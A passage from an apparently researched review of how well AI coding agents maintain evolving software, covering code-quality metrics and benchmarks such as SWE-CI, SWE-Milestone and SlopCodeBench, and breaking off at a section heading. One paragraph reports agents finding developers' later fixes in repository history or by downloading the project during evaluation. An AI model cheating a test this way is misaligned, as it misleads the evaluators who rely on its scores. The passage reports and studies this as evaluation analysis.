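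Chowdhury and colleagues investigated why earlier studies disagreed so much. They collected the histories of about 730,000 Java methods (functions that belong to a class) from 47 open-source projects. Before any adjustment for size, all seven of their metrics predicted how often developers changed a method. Many earlier researchers had tried to remove the effect of size by dividing each metric by the number of lines, but this doesn't work. A three-line method with no decisions has a cyclomatic complexity of 1, or 33 per hundred lines, so dividing by lines makes very short methods look complex.

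Chowdhury and colleagues then predicted changes from size alone and found that adding any one of the seven metrics improved the fit. A readability score, for example, improved it by at least 10% in more than four-fifths of the projects. These gains are relative, so a weak prediction would still be weak after a 10% improvement. The readability score also lost most of its value for methods longer than 32 lines, because it rated nearly all of them as equally unreadable.

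The outcome was the number and size of edits to a method during its first two years. Developers may edit a method often because users keep asking for changes to the feature it implements, so the metrics could be identifying code that changes often rather than code that is hard to change.

Gregor and colleagues followed 12 metrics of coupling, inheritance (how classes reuse features of other classes) and duplication through the longer histories of three large Java projects, with over a million lines in total. For each maintenance task, they measured the metrics just before work began and then counted the lines developers revised as a measure of effort. Every metric correlated positively with effort in some periods and negatively in others, and no correlation over a project's whole history was more than moderate. They advise against relying on any of the 12 without checking it on the project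 and for the current period.

*Code Smell Severity in Predictive Modeling*, a review of 38 studies, similarly finds that code smells are not consistently linked to measured effort after accounting for size and the amount of change, although smells in a program's overall design are associated with more faults. An owner could reasonably use metrics to decide which files to inspect first, but not to estimate how much more effort next year's changes will take.

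### An experiment on code written with AI help

Every result so far is observational, except those from the study in which Sjøberg and colleagues hired a few developers. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on whether AI assistance leaves technical debt for the next developer. The 151 participants, nearly all professionals, worked on a small Java web application of about 2,500 lines, used for finding recipes.

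In the first phase, one group added a feature with AI assistants and another added it without them. Borg and colleagues did not randomise this phase, because they let people who preferred AI tools use them. The AI group's median time was 30.7% shorter. In the second phase, 75 new people each received someone else's solution at random and had to extend it without AI.

| Second-phase result | Building on AI-assisted code | Building on unassisted code |
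|---|---|---|
| Participants | 40 | 35 |
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Mean Code Health afterwards | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median test coverage (share of lines that tests run) | 70% | 70% |

The 37-minute difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.56) because times varied so much. The 95% confidence interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. Part of the variation came from setting up unfamiliar software, and about half of all participants took breaks, so many of the recorded times are participants' own estimates.

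Borg and colleagues calculated that they needed 128 people in the second phase to reliably detect a medium-sized effect. They had 75, enough to reliably detect only large ones. The experiment is therefore good evidence against severe harm from the assistants of late 2024, but weak evidence about mild harm. It also covered only one later change, so it could not have detected harm that builds up slowly. The code itself showed small signs of trouble. An already complex function got worse in 55% of the solutions that built on AI-assisted code and 31% of the others, although people building on AI-assisted code also removed such functions more often.

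### What has changed since late 2024

Most of the AI group used GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT or Cursor to complete lines of code or answer questions, and nobody handed the whole task to an autonomous agent. One participant with 30 years of experience described having to remind the assistant constantly to follow current good practice. The second phase therefore tested code written with a person steering and correcting the AI. Coding agents can now carry out a whole request without that steering, as they would have to when maintaining software without human help.

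Agents also make it easy to produce a lot of code. Even in 2024, one participant added 10,788 lines for a feature that others finished in under a hundred. Roughly 90% of those lines were comments, tests and a styling library, and the result had the second-highest Code Health in the first phase. A score that averages over files can therefore improve while the codebase becomes several times larger, even though size is the most consistent predictor of maintenance effort.

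Borg and colleagues also summarise a study by He and colleagues that compared 806 GitHub projects before and after they adopted Cursor, using other projects as a baseline. Development sped up, but code complexity and warnings from automatic code checkers rose substantially.

### Do the metrics mean anything for agents?

Researchers have mostly validated these metrics against human outcomes, such as reading time, edits and reported faults. An agent can read a deeply nested function in seconds, but every line it loads takes up context, and it may never open the file that holds the second copy of a rule. Length and duplication might therefore matter more to agents than nesting does. This is conjecture, and so is the idea that newer measures, such as structural erosion (the share of a codebase's complexity that sits in already complex functions), are useful for agents.

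Early evidence suggests the link may be weaker for stronger systems. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026), AI models restructured files, and tests checked whether the code behaved as before. Five medium-sized models broke files with high Code Health less often than files with low scores, by about 15% for the weakest model and 30% for the strongest. With Anthropic's larger Claude Sonnet model, 86.8% of healthy files and 84.0% of unhealthy ones passed the tests, a gap that chance could explain. When Sonnet worked as an agent, it made cautious edits and broke about 5% of files. However, restructuring a file is easier to specify than adding a feature, and a cautious agent can avoid the hard parts.

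A more targeted approach is to write a check for one particular shortcut. In *Needle in the Repo*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues built 21 small C++ cases, each with a tempting shortcut and a cleaner solution, and graded the code's behaviour and structure separately. In 64 of 483 attempts, the software worked but had the wrong structure, which ordinary tests would have missed. General metrics apply to any code, but these checks catch only shortcuts that someone has anticipated.

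Improving a metric does not necessarily reduce the effort of later work either. When Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin had agents tidy a small program after each feature, the most complex functions disappeared, but the study did not show that the next request took less effort. The metrics may have captured little of what makes code hard for an agent to work on, or a program with ten features may have been too small for the tidying to help.

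## How do benchmarks test maintenance on existing projects?

If code metrics cannot show whether an agent leaves software harder to change, a more direct test is to have the agent make the later changes itself. The best-known coding benchmark, SWE-bench, does not do this. Each task gives the agent an issue, which is a report of a bug or missing feature in an open-source Python project, and the project's code from just before developers dealt with it. The agent writes its own fix, which is checked by two kinds of hidden tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass on the developers' solution, so they show whether the agent resolved the issue. Pass-to-pass tests pass on both versions and catch regressions.

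The best models now solve nearly all of SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench that people checked for quality. Vals AI, which tests models and has now archived this benchmark, lists Claude Opus 5 as solving 97 to 98% of the tasks that would take a person up to an hour and 90% of those that would take one to four hours. Only 45 of the 500 tasks would take more than an hour.

These scores are weak evidence of how well agents maintain software, because every task restarts from code that people wrote. Suppose an agent stops the tennis club's double bookings by adding an awkward special case to the calendar page. SWE-bench would record a pass and discard the edit, and the next task would start from the developers' version. The agent therefore never has to build on its own work across the 500 tasks. Three newer benchmarks, SWE-CI, SWE-EVO and SWE-Milestone, draw longer tasks from the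 histories of real projects, but only two of them require agents to build on their earlier edits.

### SWE-CI: up to twenty rounds towards a known target

To build SWE-CI, Chen and colleagues searched GitHub for Python projects with at least three years of active maintenance, more than 500 stars (users' bookmarks) and a set of tests. In each of the 4,923 projects that qualified, they looked for stretches of history in which the project's dependencies, the outside packages it relies on, stayed the same. The first and last versions in each stretch became a starting version and a target version. After dropping pairs that were too similar or would not run, they kept the 100 with the longest stretches, from 68 repositories. On average, the two versions are 233 days and 71 commits (recorded edits) apart.

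One task proceeds as follows:

1. The benchmark runs the target version's tests on the current code and lists the failures.
2. An agent called the Architect reads the failing tests and the code, and writes down at most five urgent requirements.
3. A second agent, the Programmer, edits the code to meet them.
4. The benchmark runs the tests again, and the next round starts from the edited code. The task ends after 20 rounds at most.

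The same model normally plays both roles. Only the start and end points come from the project's history. The Architect decides the order of the work in between, so the agents do not replay the 71 commits.

After each round, the benchmark computes a normalised change, *a*, the share of the gap to the target that the agents have closed. If the starting version passes 200 tests and the target passes 300, code that passes 250 scores 0.5. If the code passes fewer tests than the starting version, the benchmark divides the loss by the starting number instead, so code that passes 150 tests scores −50/200, or −0.25. The scale runs from −1, where every test that used to pass now fails, to 1, where the agents have reached the target.

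EvoScore combines the rounds into a weighted average:

EvoScore = (γ¹*a*₁ + γ²*a*₂ + … + γᴺ*a*ɴ) / (γ¹ + γ² + … + γᴺ)

When γ is 1, every round counts equally. When γ is larger, later rounds count for more, on the reasoning that the effects of careless early work show up late. Here are two invented runs of five rounds each:

| Round | Weight when γ = 1.5 | Run that starts fast and decays | Run that starts slowly and improves |
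|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3.38 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 5.06 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 7.59 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

With γ at 1, both runs score 0.60. At 1.5, the decaying run scores 0.52 and the improving run 0.68. At 2, they score 0.48 and 0.72.

EvoScore rewards finishing the job more than writing clean code. An agent that closes the whole gap in the first round and then stops changing the code would score 1 for any γ, even if the code is messy. Chen and colleagues found that models rank in much the same order by EvoScore as by solved rate, the share of tasks in which the agents end up meeting every requirement. They take this as evidence that EvoScore captures long-term ability, but it could equally mean that both numbers mostly reflect general coding skill. The changes in rank as γ rises, giving later rounds more weight, are better evidence that EvoScore measures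 something more. Models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and MiniMax fall in the rankings as γ rises, while the Kimi, GLM and Qwen models move up.

### How often do agents avoid breaking anything?

The zero-regression rate is the share of SWE-CI tasks in which the agents never break a passing test. In the revised SWE-CI paper, which covers 20 models from eight providers, the rate is below 0.25 for most models. Only two, both from Anthropic's Claude Opus series, exceed 0.5. Most models also finish fewer than half of the tasks.

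The rate probably makes agents look worse than they would be in practice. The prompts let both agents read the tests but forbid them to run any. A programmer who could run the tests would notice many of these regressions and fix them before handing in the work, and continuous integration would block most of the rest. SWE-CI also counts a regression even if the agents repair it in the next round.

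Stronger models finish early, so they have fewer rounds in which to break something. The gap in zero-regression rate between strong and weak models may therefore be wider than it would be over an equal number of changes. A model that edited nothing would have a perfect zero-regression rate, so the rate means little without the solved rate.

The evidence that regressions grow more common over a run is also weak. Regressions became more common for 12 of 20 models, only slightly more than the ten expected by chance. For 11 of the 20, each regression affected a smaller part of the test suite as the rounds went on.

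Chen and colleagues also compared the agents' code with the developers' code on the tasks the agents solved. Fifteen of the 20 models did better than the developers on Pylint, a tool that checks conventions such as naming and line length, but all 20 did worse on the Maintainability Index. The models also changed fewer lines, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the developers used their extra lines to structure the code better. That is plausible, but splitting code into smaller pieces also improves the index, even if it doesn't make the next change easier.

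### SWE-EVO: a whole release in one go

A release is a numbered version of a program, usually published with notes that list what has changed. *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) turned 48 releases of seven Python projects into tasks. The agent receives the code of one version, the notes for the next, and the text of any linked issues and pull requests, and has to make all the changes. The developers' solutions edit 21 files and about 610 lines on average, compared with about 33 lines for a SWE-bench task. On average, 874 tests check the result, and a task counts as resolved only if all the relevant ones pass.

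GPT-5.2 solved 72.8% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified and 22.9% on SWE-EVO. In the 2026 revision of the paper, Le and colleagues report a best result of 25%, by GPT-5.4.

Le and colleagues also report results above 25%. With SWE-agent, one of the two agent programs they used to run the models, GLM-4.7 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI resolved 39.6% of the tasks and GLM-5 resolved 37.5%. With the other program, OpenHands, the same models resolved 4.2% and 8.3%, a difference Le and colleagues attribute to sensitivity to the agent program. However, they also report that about 64% of the tasks were not solved by any combination of model and program, which means no single combination could have solved more than about 36%. The SWE-agent scores and the 64% therefore cannot come from the same set of runs, and the 25% is the safer figure until someone explains the mismatch.

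Even the 25% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 48 tasks. Each task is worth about two percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 15% to 39%.

The fall from 72.8% to 22.9% may come from all-or-nothing grading of bigger tasks rather than from an inability to cope with evolving software. An agent that gets each change right 72.8% of the time, independently, gets five in a row right only about 20% of the time. A release often bundles more than five changes. The tasks that no model solved drew on an average of 14.8 pull requests, compared with 1.7 for the easiest group. Le and colleagues also capped each attempt at 100 steps and set the models to medium reasoning effort, which may have been too little for work across 21 files.

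A softer measure, the Fix Rate, is the share of fail-to-pass tests that the agent fixes, or zero if any pass-to-pass test breaks. It reflects partial progress on the request, but an attempt that does the requested work and breaks one old behaviour scores zero.

SWE-EVO shares SWE-bench's main limitation. The agent starts from code that people wrote and submits one final version, so it never has to build on its own earlier decisions. Le and colleagues chose this design because splitting a release into separate pull requests would have made the test more like repeated bug fixing. SWE-EVO is a good test of large changes, but it cannot show whether agents perform worse as changes accumulate.

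### SWE-Milestone: a chain of dependent features

The third benchmark, now called *SWE-Milestone*, appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 as *EvoClaw*. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) base its tasks on milestones, which are groups of commits that together achieve one goal. They argue that single commits are too small and uneven to make good tasks, since many only correct a spelling mistake, while whole releases hide the order in which developers built things.

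SWE-Milestone uses AI agents to group each project's commits into milestones and build a graph of which milestones depend on others. At the tennis club, split payments might be one milestone and junior discounts another. A treasurer's report covering both could start only after the two were finished, but the discounts would not have to wait for the split payments. The benchmark has 98 milestones and 109 dependencies across seven projects in Go, Rust, Java, TypeScript and Python. The average milestone changes 27 files and has a specification of about 1,350 words.

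The agent begins with an old release and a list of the milestones it can start immediately. When it finishes a milestone, it tags the code as its only submission for that milestone. The benchmark grades a copy of the code in a separate environment while the agent continues in the same codebase with any milestones that have become available. For comparison, Deng and colleagues also ran each milestone in isolation, starting from the developers' code.

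The score has two ingredients. Recall is the share of the required fail-to-pass tests that the agent fixes. Precision compares fixes with breakages:

precision = (tests fixed + 1) / (tests fixed + tests broken + 1)

The milestone's score is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, so it is low if either one is low. Suppose a milestone requires 20 new tests to pass, and the agent gets 16 of them to pass but breaks 34 old ones. Recall is 0.8, precision is 17/51, or 0.33, and the score is 0.47. The average milestone has 6,218 old tests, so in this example breaking about half a percent of them cuts the score nearly in half.

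In isolation, the strongest models score above 80%. When they have to build on their own work, the best result is 38%:

| Model (agent program) | Score | Recall | Precision | Milestones fully resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (OpenHands) | 38.0% | 55.2% | 37.3% | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Claude Code) | 36.3% | 56.3% | 37.8% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Claude Code) | 29.6% | 47.6% | 29.6% | 5.9% |
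| GPT-5.3-Codex (Codex CLI) | 28.9% | 49.7% | 27.8% | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Claude Code) | 25.9% | 40.8% | 28.0% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Gemini CLI) | 24.3% | 32.7% | 25.5% | 13.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Claude Code) | 15.2% | 28.5% | 18.9% | 5.5% |

The largest drop was on scikit-learn, a machine learning library, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. The conference's plain-language summary says that agents fully completed 13% of projects, but the figure is the share of milestones they fully completed, most of which came early in the sequence.

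Of the three, this is the strongest evidence that agents do worse when they build on their own code, because the milestones are the same in both settings and only the starting code differs. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to regressions. Over a run, recall kept growing at a nearly steady pace while precision levelled off. They take this to mean that agents can still build new features but cannot stop old ones from breaking.

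That explanation is incomplete, because agents also delivered fewer of the requested features in the continuous setting than in isolation. A model needs recall of at least two-thirds to average above 80% in isolation, but the best recall in the continuous setting was 56%. Some of that loss was indirect, since a faulty change sometimes prevented later tests from running. The list of old tests that must keep passing also appears to come from the original history. If so, a test that an agent breaks early and never repairs counts against every later milestone, so part of the decline is the same mistake counted many times.

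*EvoClaw*, Deng and Chen's blog post about the benchmark, projects a ceiling of roughly 45% for Claude Opus 4.6, however long the model continues. The projection comes from fitting a curve that always levels off, so it can estimate the height of a ceiling but cannot show that one exists. The data cover at most 23 milestones per project.

Deng and colleagues' results show how the effort needed for each change varies as changes accumulate. They divided the number of turns agents needed for a milestone in the continuous setting by the number they needed for the same milestone in isolation. The ratio was slightly above 1 at first, then fell to about 0.83 in the first half of the run, because the agents already knew the code and did not have to explore it again. It rose in the later stages as they spent more time debugging. At the end, some agents edited the same files repeatedly and others gave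 up early. An agent that remembers its earlier work can therefore need fewer turns per change than one that starts afresh, at least until accumulated errors require more debugging.

### How old are the newest scores?

The newest models in the July 2026 version of the SWE-Milestone paper are Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The newest in the SWE-EVO revision is GPT-5.4, and GLM-5 is among the newest of the 20 models in the 2026 SWE-CI paper. Vals AI's table for SWE-bench Verified already includes Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6.

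Those missing generations matter a great deal because newer models have scored higher. Between versions 4.5 and 4.6, Claude Sonnet nearly doubled its SWE-Milestone score, from 15% to 30%, and Claude Opus gained ten percentage points. On SWE-CI, newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same provider, and the gains were larger for models released in 2026. Current agents would very probably beat every score given here, but by an unknown margin. *FeatureArc* (2026), which tests agents on evolving features, cites newer benchmarks including SWE-Chain, for successive package upgrades, and ChainSWE, for repairs of several bugs.

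### Someone has already written the answer

All three benchmarks depend on a target that developers reached months or years ago. Grading is possible because the tests already exist, but agents get help that a real maintainer would not have.

On SWE-CI, the Architect gets direct help because it reads the tests for features that nobody has built yet. On SWE-Milestone, an AI model wrote the specifications from the developers' finished code, and people then checked them for leaks. Reviewers revised 71% of the milestones at least once. Of these revisions, 39% removed details of how the developers had implemented the change and 31% removed hints about the tests. The final specifications are still far more precise than a tennis club's request for "junior discounts". They can settle questions that a maintainer would otherwise have to think about, such as what happens to a refund when one player of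 four is a junior.

The same checking process affects the isolated scores. The reviewers had a strong coding agent attempt each milestone from its specification and added missing information where it failed, until leading models typically scored 80 to 90%. The "above 80%" figure therefore partly reflects how Deng and colleagues built the benchmark. It shows that each milestone is solvable, as the comparison requires, but it doesn't measure how well agents handle ordinary requests.

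None of the three benchmarks reports how human developers would score under the same rules. The original developers' code passes the tests by construction, so agents are implicitly measured against a perfect score. Human developers who had to meet the same specifications without seeing the hidden tests would also break things, but how often is unknown.

### Models may have seen the future of these projects

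Popular open-source code, including the later versions that the benchmarks use as targets, is likely to be in the models' training data. Deng and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the large gaps between leading models suggest it has little effect on their ranking. The argument is weak, because differences in how much the models had memorised would also produce gaps.

Memorisation could widen the difference between isolated and continuous scores. In isolation, the agent starts from code that matches what it may remember, so a remembered solution fits. After ten milestones of its own work, the code has drifted from the original and the remembered solution fits less well. Part of the apparent effect of accumulated mistakes could therefore come from the agent benefiting less from memorisation. Nobody has tested this, but it could be tested by running the benchmark on private repositories,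 which Deng and colleagues suggest as a way to reduce contamination.

Agents can also look up the answer while they work. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how agents with unrestricted command-line access may find the developers' later fix in a repository's stored history or download the published project. Evaluators can prevent both. For example, the test environment in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* has no network access and no history from after the issue, and Le and colleagues blocked internet access for SWE-EVO.

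### Short chains and well-kept projects

All three benchmarks have far fewer steps than the roughly 1,750 changes of a seven-year run. SWE-CI stops after 20 rounds, SWE-Milestone has between 9 and 23 milestones per project, and SWE-EVO has a single step. Counting steps somewhat understates the work in SWE-Milestone, because its milestones are large. An average project has 14 of them at about 570 lines each, or roughly 8,000 lines in total. That is as much code as 470 changes of 17 lines, the size Pan and colleagues found typical. But the agent makes only 14 submissions, so it has far fewer chances to misread a request or build on an old mistake than it would over 470 small changes.

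Short chains also give technical debt little chance to matter, because most changes don't touch the same code. *EvoArena* (2026) includes a benchmark built from chains of real updates, mostly to Go projects. Of the 443 updates that were not first in their chain, only 29.8% modified a file that any earlier update had touched, and 14.2% modified a file from the update just before. An agent could write bad code in one file and make a dozen more changes before opening it again. The benchmark cannot measure the effect of an agent's own technical debt, because each step starts from the developers' accumulated code.

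The choice of projects favours agents as well. SWE-CI and SWE-EVO contain only Python code, and SWE-EVO draws heavily on one project, the data-versioning tool DVC. SWE-Milestone covers five languages, but all three benchmarks need projects with many reliable tests. Much business software has few tests, so an agent working on it would get less warning when it broke something.

Some kinds of maintenance are nearly absent from these benchmarks. SWE-CI uses only stretches of history in which the dependencies did not change, so it excludes the adaptive work of upgrading to a new version of an outside package. SWE-EVO's release notes seldom cover security warnings or dependency updates. SWE-Milestone includes some of this work. One milestone upgrades a Go project to a new major version of the library it uses to access the Redis database, which requires changing import paths, rewriting the code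 that measures each database call, and handling errors differently.

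## What happens when agents keep extending their own code?

In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), an agent starts from an empty folder, writes a small program, and then extends its own code to meet one new requirement after another. Any flaw in the structure is therefore the agent's own, whereas in benchmarks drawn from project histories the agent works inside a structure that other people designed. *SlopCodeBench* measures both whether the program works and how much "slop" (slang for bulky, low-quality AI output) builds up.

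### How a problem runs

The researchers wrote 36 problems by hand, including a password manager, a backup scheduler and a spreadsheet grader. Each problem has three to eight stages, called checkpoints, for a total of 196. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a specification that covers only the commands or web requests the program accepts and the output it returns. The agent chooses the files, functions and data structures. It sees a few examples but never the tests or their results.

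The agent starts each checkpoint in a new session with only the code from the previous one, so it cannot recall why it built the program as it did. It also does not know which requirements are coming. The specifications would suit any programming language, but all the published runs use Python.

Hidden tests then check the program from the outside. Core tests cover behaviour that the specification states or shows, error tests cover bad input and other failures, and functionality tests cover the remaining cases more thoroughly. From the second checkpoint on, regression tests repeat all the tests from earlier checkpoints.

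### A search tool in five checkpoints

One problem asks for a command-line tool that searches a folder of source code and prints a record of every match:

1. Search Python files for exact text or for a regular expression, which is a text pattern with wildcards.
2. Search JavaScript and C++ files as well.
3. Search by structure. A pattern can contain placeholders that stand for any piece of code, and the output has to report what each placeholder matched.
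4. Add rules that select particular kinds of code element, and automatic fixes for what the tool finds.
5. Search Go, Rust and Java files.

The obvious program for the first checkpoint loops over the rules, looks for each one in the text and builds the match record inside the loop. Text search works the same way in any language, so the second checkpoint needs little more than a longer list of file extensions. Structural search, however, requires the tool to parse each language. An agent can handle structural matches in the existing code path or add a second one.

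Most chose the second path. Orlanski's *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers* reproduces code that several models wrote at the third checkpoint. GPT-5.2-Codex wrote one function of more than 140 lines that builds the match record in four separate places. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max made its main loop skip the new rules and handled them in another loop with its own copy of the record-building code. Claude Opus 4.5 extended the existing function and put the parsing in a separate class, which is roughly what a careful developer would do. In a later comparison, Orlanski found that GPT-5.3-Codex had built a good shared interface at the first checkpoint and then bypassed it at the third.

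These choices create extra work at later checkpoints. If the match record needs a new field, an agent with four copies of the code has to add it four times, and missing one leaves a bug that affects only some kinds of rule. An agent that wrote language-specific logic into its search code has to rework it for three more languages at the fifth checkpoint. Orlanski and colleagues show one finished solution in which a single 117-line function contains nearly all the program's decision logic.

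In the benchmark's first trial, almost every agent passed the first two checkpoints and none passed any after that. Newer models came closer. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 40 of 44 tests at the third checkpoint and 94 of 101 at the fifth, while GPT-5.3-Codex passed 36 and 88. Orlanski traces GPT-5.3-Codex's lower score to a strict parser that rejects valid patterns. An agent could also make that mistake in tidy code, so copied code does not explain all of these failures.

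### Measuring erosion and verbosity

Structural erosion starts from the "mass" of each function *f*:

mass(*f*) = cyclomatic complexity of *f* × √(lines of code in *f*)

Erosion = mass of all functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

The square root keeps length from dominating the result. Suppose the tennis club's booking site had only four functions:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
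|---|---|---|---|
| Book a court | 12 | 36 | 12 × 6 = 72 |
| Show the calendar | 4 | 36 | 4 × 6 = 24 |
| Work out a refund | 5 | 9 | 5 × 3 = 15 |
| Send a reminder | 3 | 9 | 3 × 3 = 9 |

Only the booking function has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 72/120, or 0.60. The club then asks for junior discounts. If the agent adds three decisions and 13 lines to the booking function, that function's mass becomes 15 × 7 = 105 and erosion rises to 105/153, or 0.69. If it instead writes a separate function with 16 lines and a complexity of 4, erosion falls to 72/136, or 0.53.

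The cutoff also makes a low erosion score easy to get. Splitting the original booking function into two pieces with complexities of 6 and 7 would bring erosion to zero without changing the program's decisions. Something like this may have happened between model generations. GPT-5.4 scored lower on erosion than GPT-5.3-Codex, but Orlanski found that it also wrote 53% more classes and more than twice as many functions that only call another function.

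Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

Verbosity = lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other code / all lines

Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated, and a line that is both counts once. If the booking site's 90 lines include 12 wasteful lines and 18 duplicated ones, with 3 in both groups, verbosity is 27/90, or 0.30. Orlanski and colleagues wrote 137 rules to detect wasteful patterns, such as a hand-written comparison where Python's built-in `min()` would do. They drew the rules partly from agents' code and from complaints on social media, so the measure detects agents' bad habits better than people's.

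The study measured code repetition and the concentration of complexity separately, instead of using a composite such as the Maintainability Index, because either can increase without the other.

### Code quality fell and costs rose

Orlanski and colleagues ran 15 models with a prompt that told them only to implement the specification and track the outside packages they used. No model passed every checkpoint of any problem. Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions per program grew from 3.6 to 23.7.

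The pattern is most extreme in a problem called forge, a command-line tool for managing computing resources. Claude Opus 4.7 began with a main function of 38 lines and a complexity of 13. By the eighth and last checkpoint, the function had 240 lines and a complexity of 92, which makes its mass about 18 times larger. The agent had replaced a standard Python tool for reading command options with hand-written code and repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options.

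The average cost of a checkpoint rose by a factor of 2.2 between the first and the last, a handful of steps later. If maintenance can continue indefinitely, the cost of comparable changes should stay level. But the later requests may have been harder, and nobody ran the same request on both a clean program and one that had already been extended repeatedly. Program size is a likelier cause of the increase than bad structure. In the researchers' analysis, the number of lines had a correlation of 0.50 with the cost of the next checkpoint, against 0.17 for erosion. An agent that begins each checkpoint without a memory of earlier ones has to read more code as the program grows.

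The share of checkpoints that passed all core tests also fell, from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end. The share that passed all functionality tests fell less, from 62.7% to 57.7%.

### Is human code any better?

To see how ordinary projects compare, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python repositories, from hobby projects to major frameworks. The agents' code was 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose:

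| | Human repositories | Agent checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Mean erosion | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Mean verbosity | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Erosion rose over time | 53% | 77% |
| Verbosity rose over time | 68% | 75.5% |

The difference in level is large, and popularity does not explain it, since hobby projects and projects with over 10,000 stars had similar erosion. The difference also appears outside the benchmark. Sebastian (2026), in *If coding is solved, what now?*, measured his own AI-written projects at the software company Earendil and found verbosity of up to 0.4 and erosion of up to 0.75. He also found that counting added lines was a surprisingly good measure of sloppiness, at least until someone optimises for it.

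The comparison still favors the human projects somewhat. They are larger and many are mature, while the agents wrote small programs from scratch. A small command-line program often has one big main function that holds much of its mass, so people who start a project the same way might also score badly.

The speed of decline is harder to compare. Erosion grew by 0.026 per checkpoint for agents and by a median of 0.005 per step for human projects, but checkpoints and steps measure different amounts of work. A checkpoint is a whole new feature, while a human step is the gap between two of at most 30 commits sampled from a project's history, which could cover a year's work in an old project or a few days in a new one. Verbosity rose almost as often in human repositories as in agents' programs, so software seems to grow more verbose whether people or agents write it, though agents start from a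 much worse level.

High erosion does not prevent maintenance either. SciPy and scikit-learn, two large and mature scientific libraries, score 0.44 and 0.41.

### Asking for cleaner code

An owner's first idea would be to ask the agent to write better code. Orlanski and colleagues tried this on three models. Their "anti-slop" prompt lists habits to avoid, including oversized functions, deep nesting and needless error handling:

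| Model | Erosion, default prompt | Erosion, anti-slop | Strict solve rate, default | Strict solve rate, anti-slop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 10.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 14.8% | 9.2% |

The strict solve rate is the share of checkpoints at which every test passes. A second prompt, which asked the agent to plan first and refactor at the end, reduced erosion less than the first did but reduced the strict solve rate more. Both prompts raised the cost per checkpoint, by 12.1% on average.

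The prompts produced cleaner code at the start, but it still got worse at about the same rate as without them, by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. Only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt finished a problem with better code than it started with. If the decline stays steady, code that starts with 20 points less erosion because of a prompt will take about 15 checkpoints to reach the level where it would have started without the prompt. That delay matters for a program that will change a dozen times, but hardly at all for one that will change 1,750 times.

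The fall in solve rates may be partly luck. GPT-5.5 lost 11 of its 29 solved checkpoints under the anti-slop prompt, but each figure comes from a single run, and a mistake at one checkpoint can cause failures at several later ones. The results contain no evidence that cleaner code helped the agents pass more tests.

### Strict, isolated and core scores

The benchmark's three main scores differ mostly in how they treat old mistakes:

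- **Strict:** every test passes, including those from earlier checkpoints.
- **Isolated:** every test for the current checkpoint passes, whatever happens to the earlier ones.
- **Core:** only the tests of explicitly described behaviour have to pass.

These scores differ widely. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest core score, 74.0%, but its strict score in the same run is 14.3%. A SlopCodeBench result is therefore ambiguous without the name of the score.

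The data company Snorkel AI, which funds the project through a grants programme, publishes the scores. The table lists OpenAI's models in rough order of release, judged by the version of OpenAI's agent program used in each run. For each model, it shows the run with the highest strict score in the *SlopCode Bench* listing as of November 2026.

| Model | Strict | Isolated | Core | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
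| GPT-5.2-Codex | 9.7% | 21.9% | 56.1% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 11.2% | 26.0% | 60.7% | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 23.5% | 62.8% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% | 0.66 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 15.3% | 25.5% | 67.9% | 0.79 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 14.8% | 29.1% | 65.8% | 0.70 |

GPT-5.2-Codex dates from late 2025. GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 date from 5 February 2026, according to Interconnects' *Opus 4.6, Codex 5.3, and the post-benchmark era* (2026). Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 scored 9.2%, 9.7% and 8.2%, and Opus 5.5 later scored 14.3%. The listing does not yet include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

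Strict scores rose by about two-thirds from GPT-5.2-Codex to GPT-6 Astra, a modest gain over a period in which time horizons doubled repeatedly. They have barely moved since GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra's lead of 1.5 percentage points is three checkpoints out of 196, and rerunning the same model could shift its score by that much. When Orlanski repeated three problems 21 times with two older models, the typical spread in test pass rates within a set-up grew from 12% of the average at the first checkpoint to 31% at the last.

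The evidence for a plateau is therefore strong enough to rule out a recent leap in strict scores, but the ranking of the top few models means little.

### One early mistake can spoil the rest

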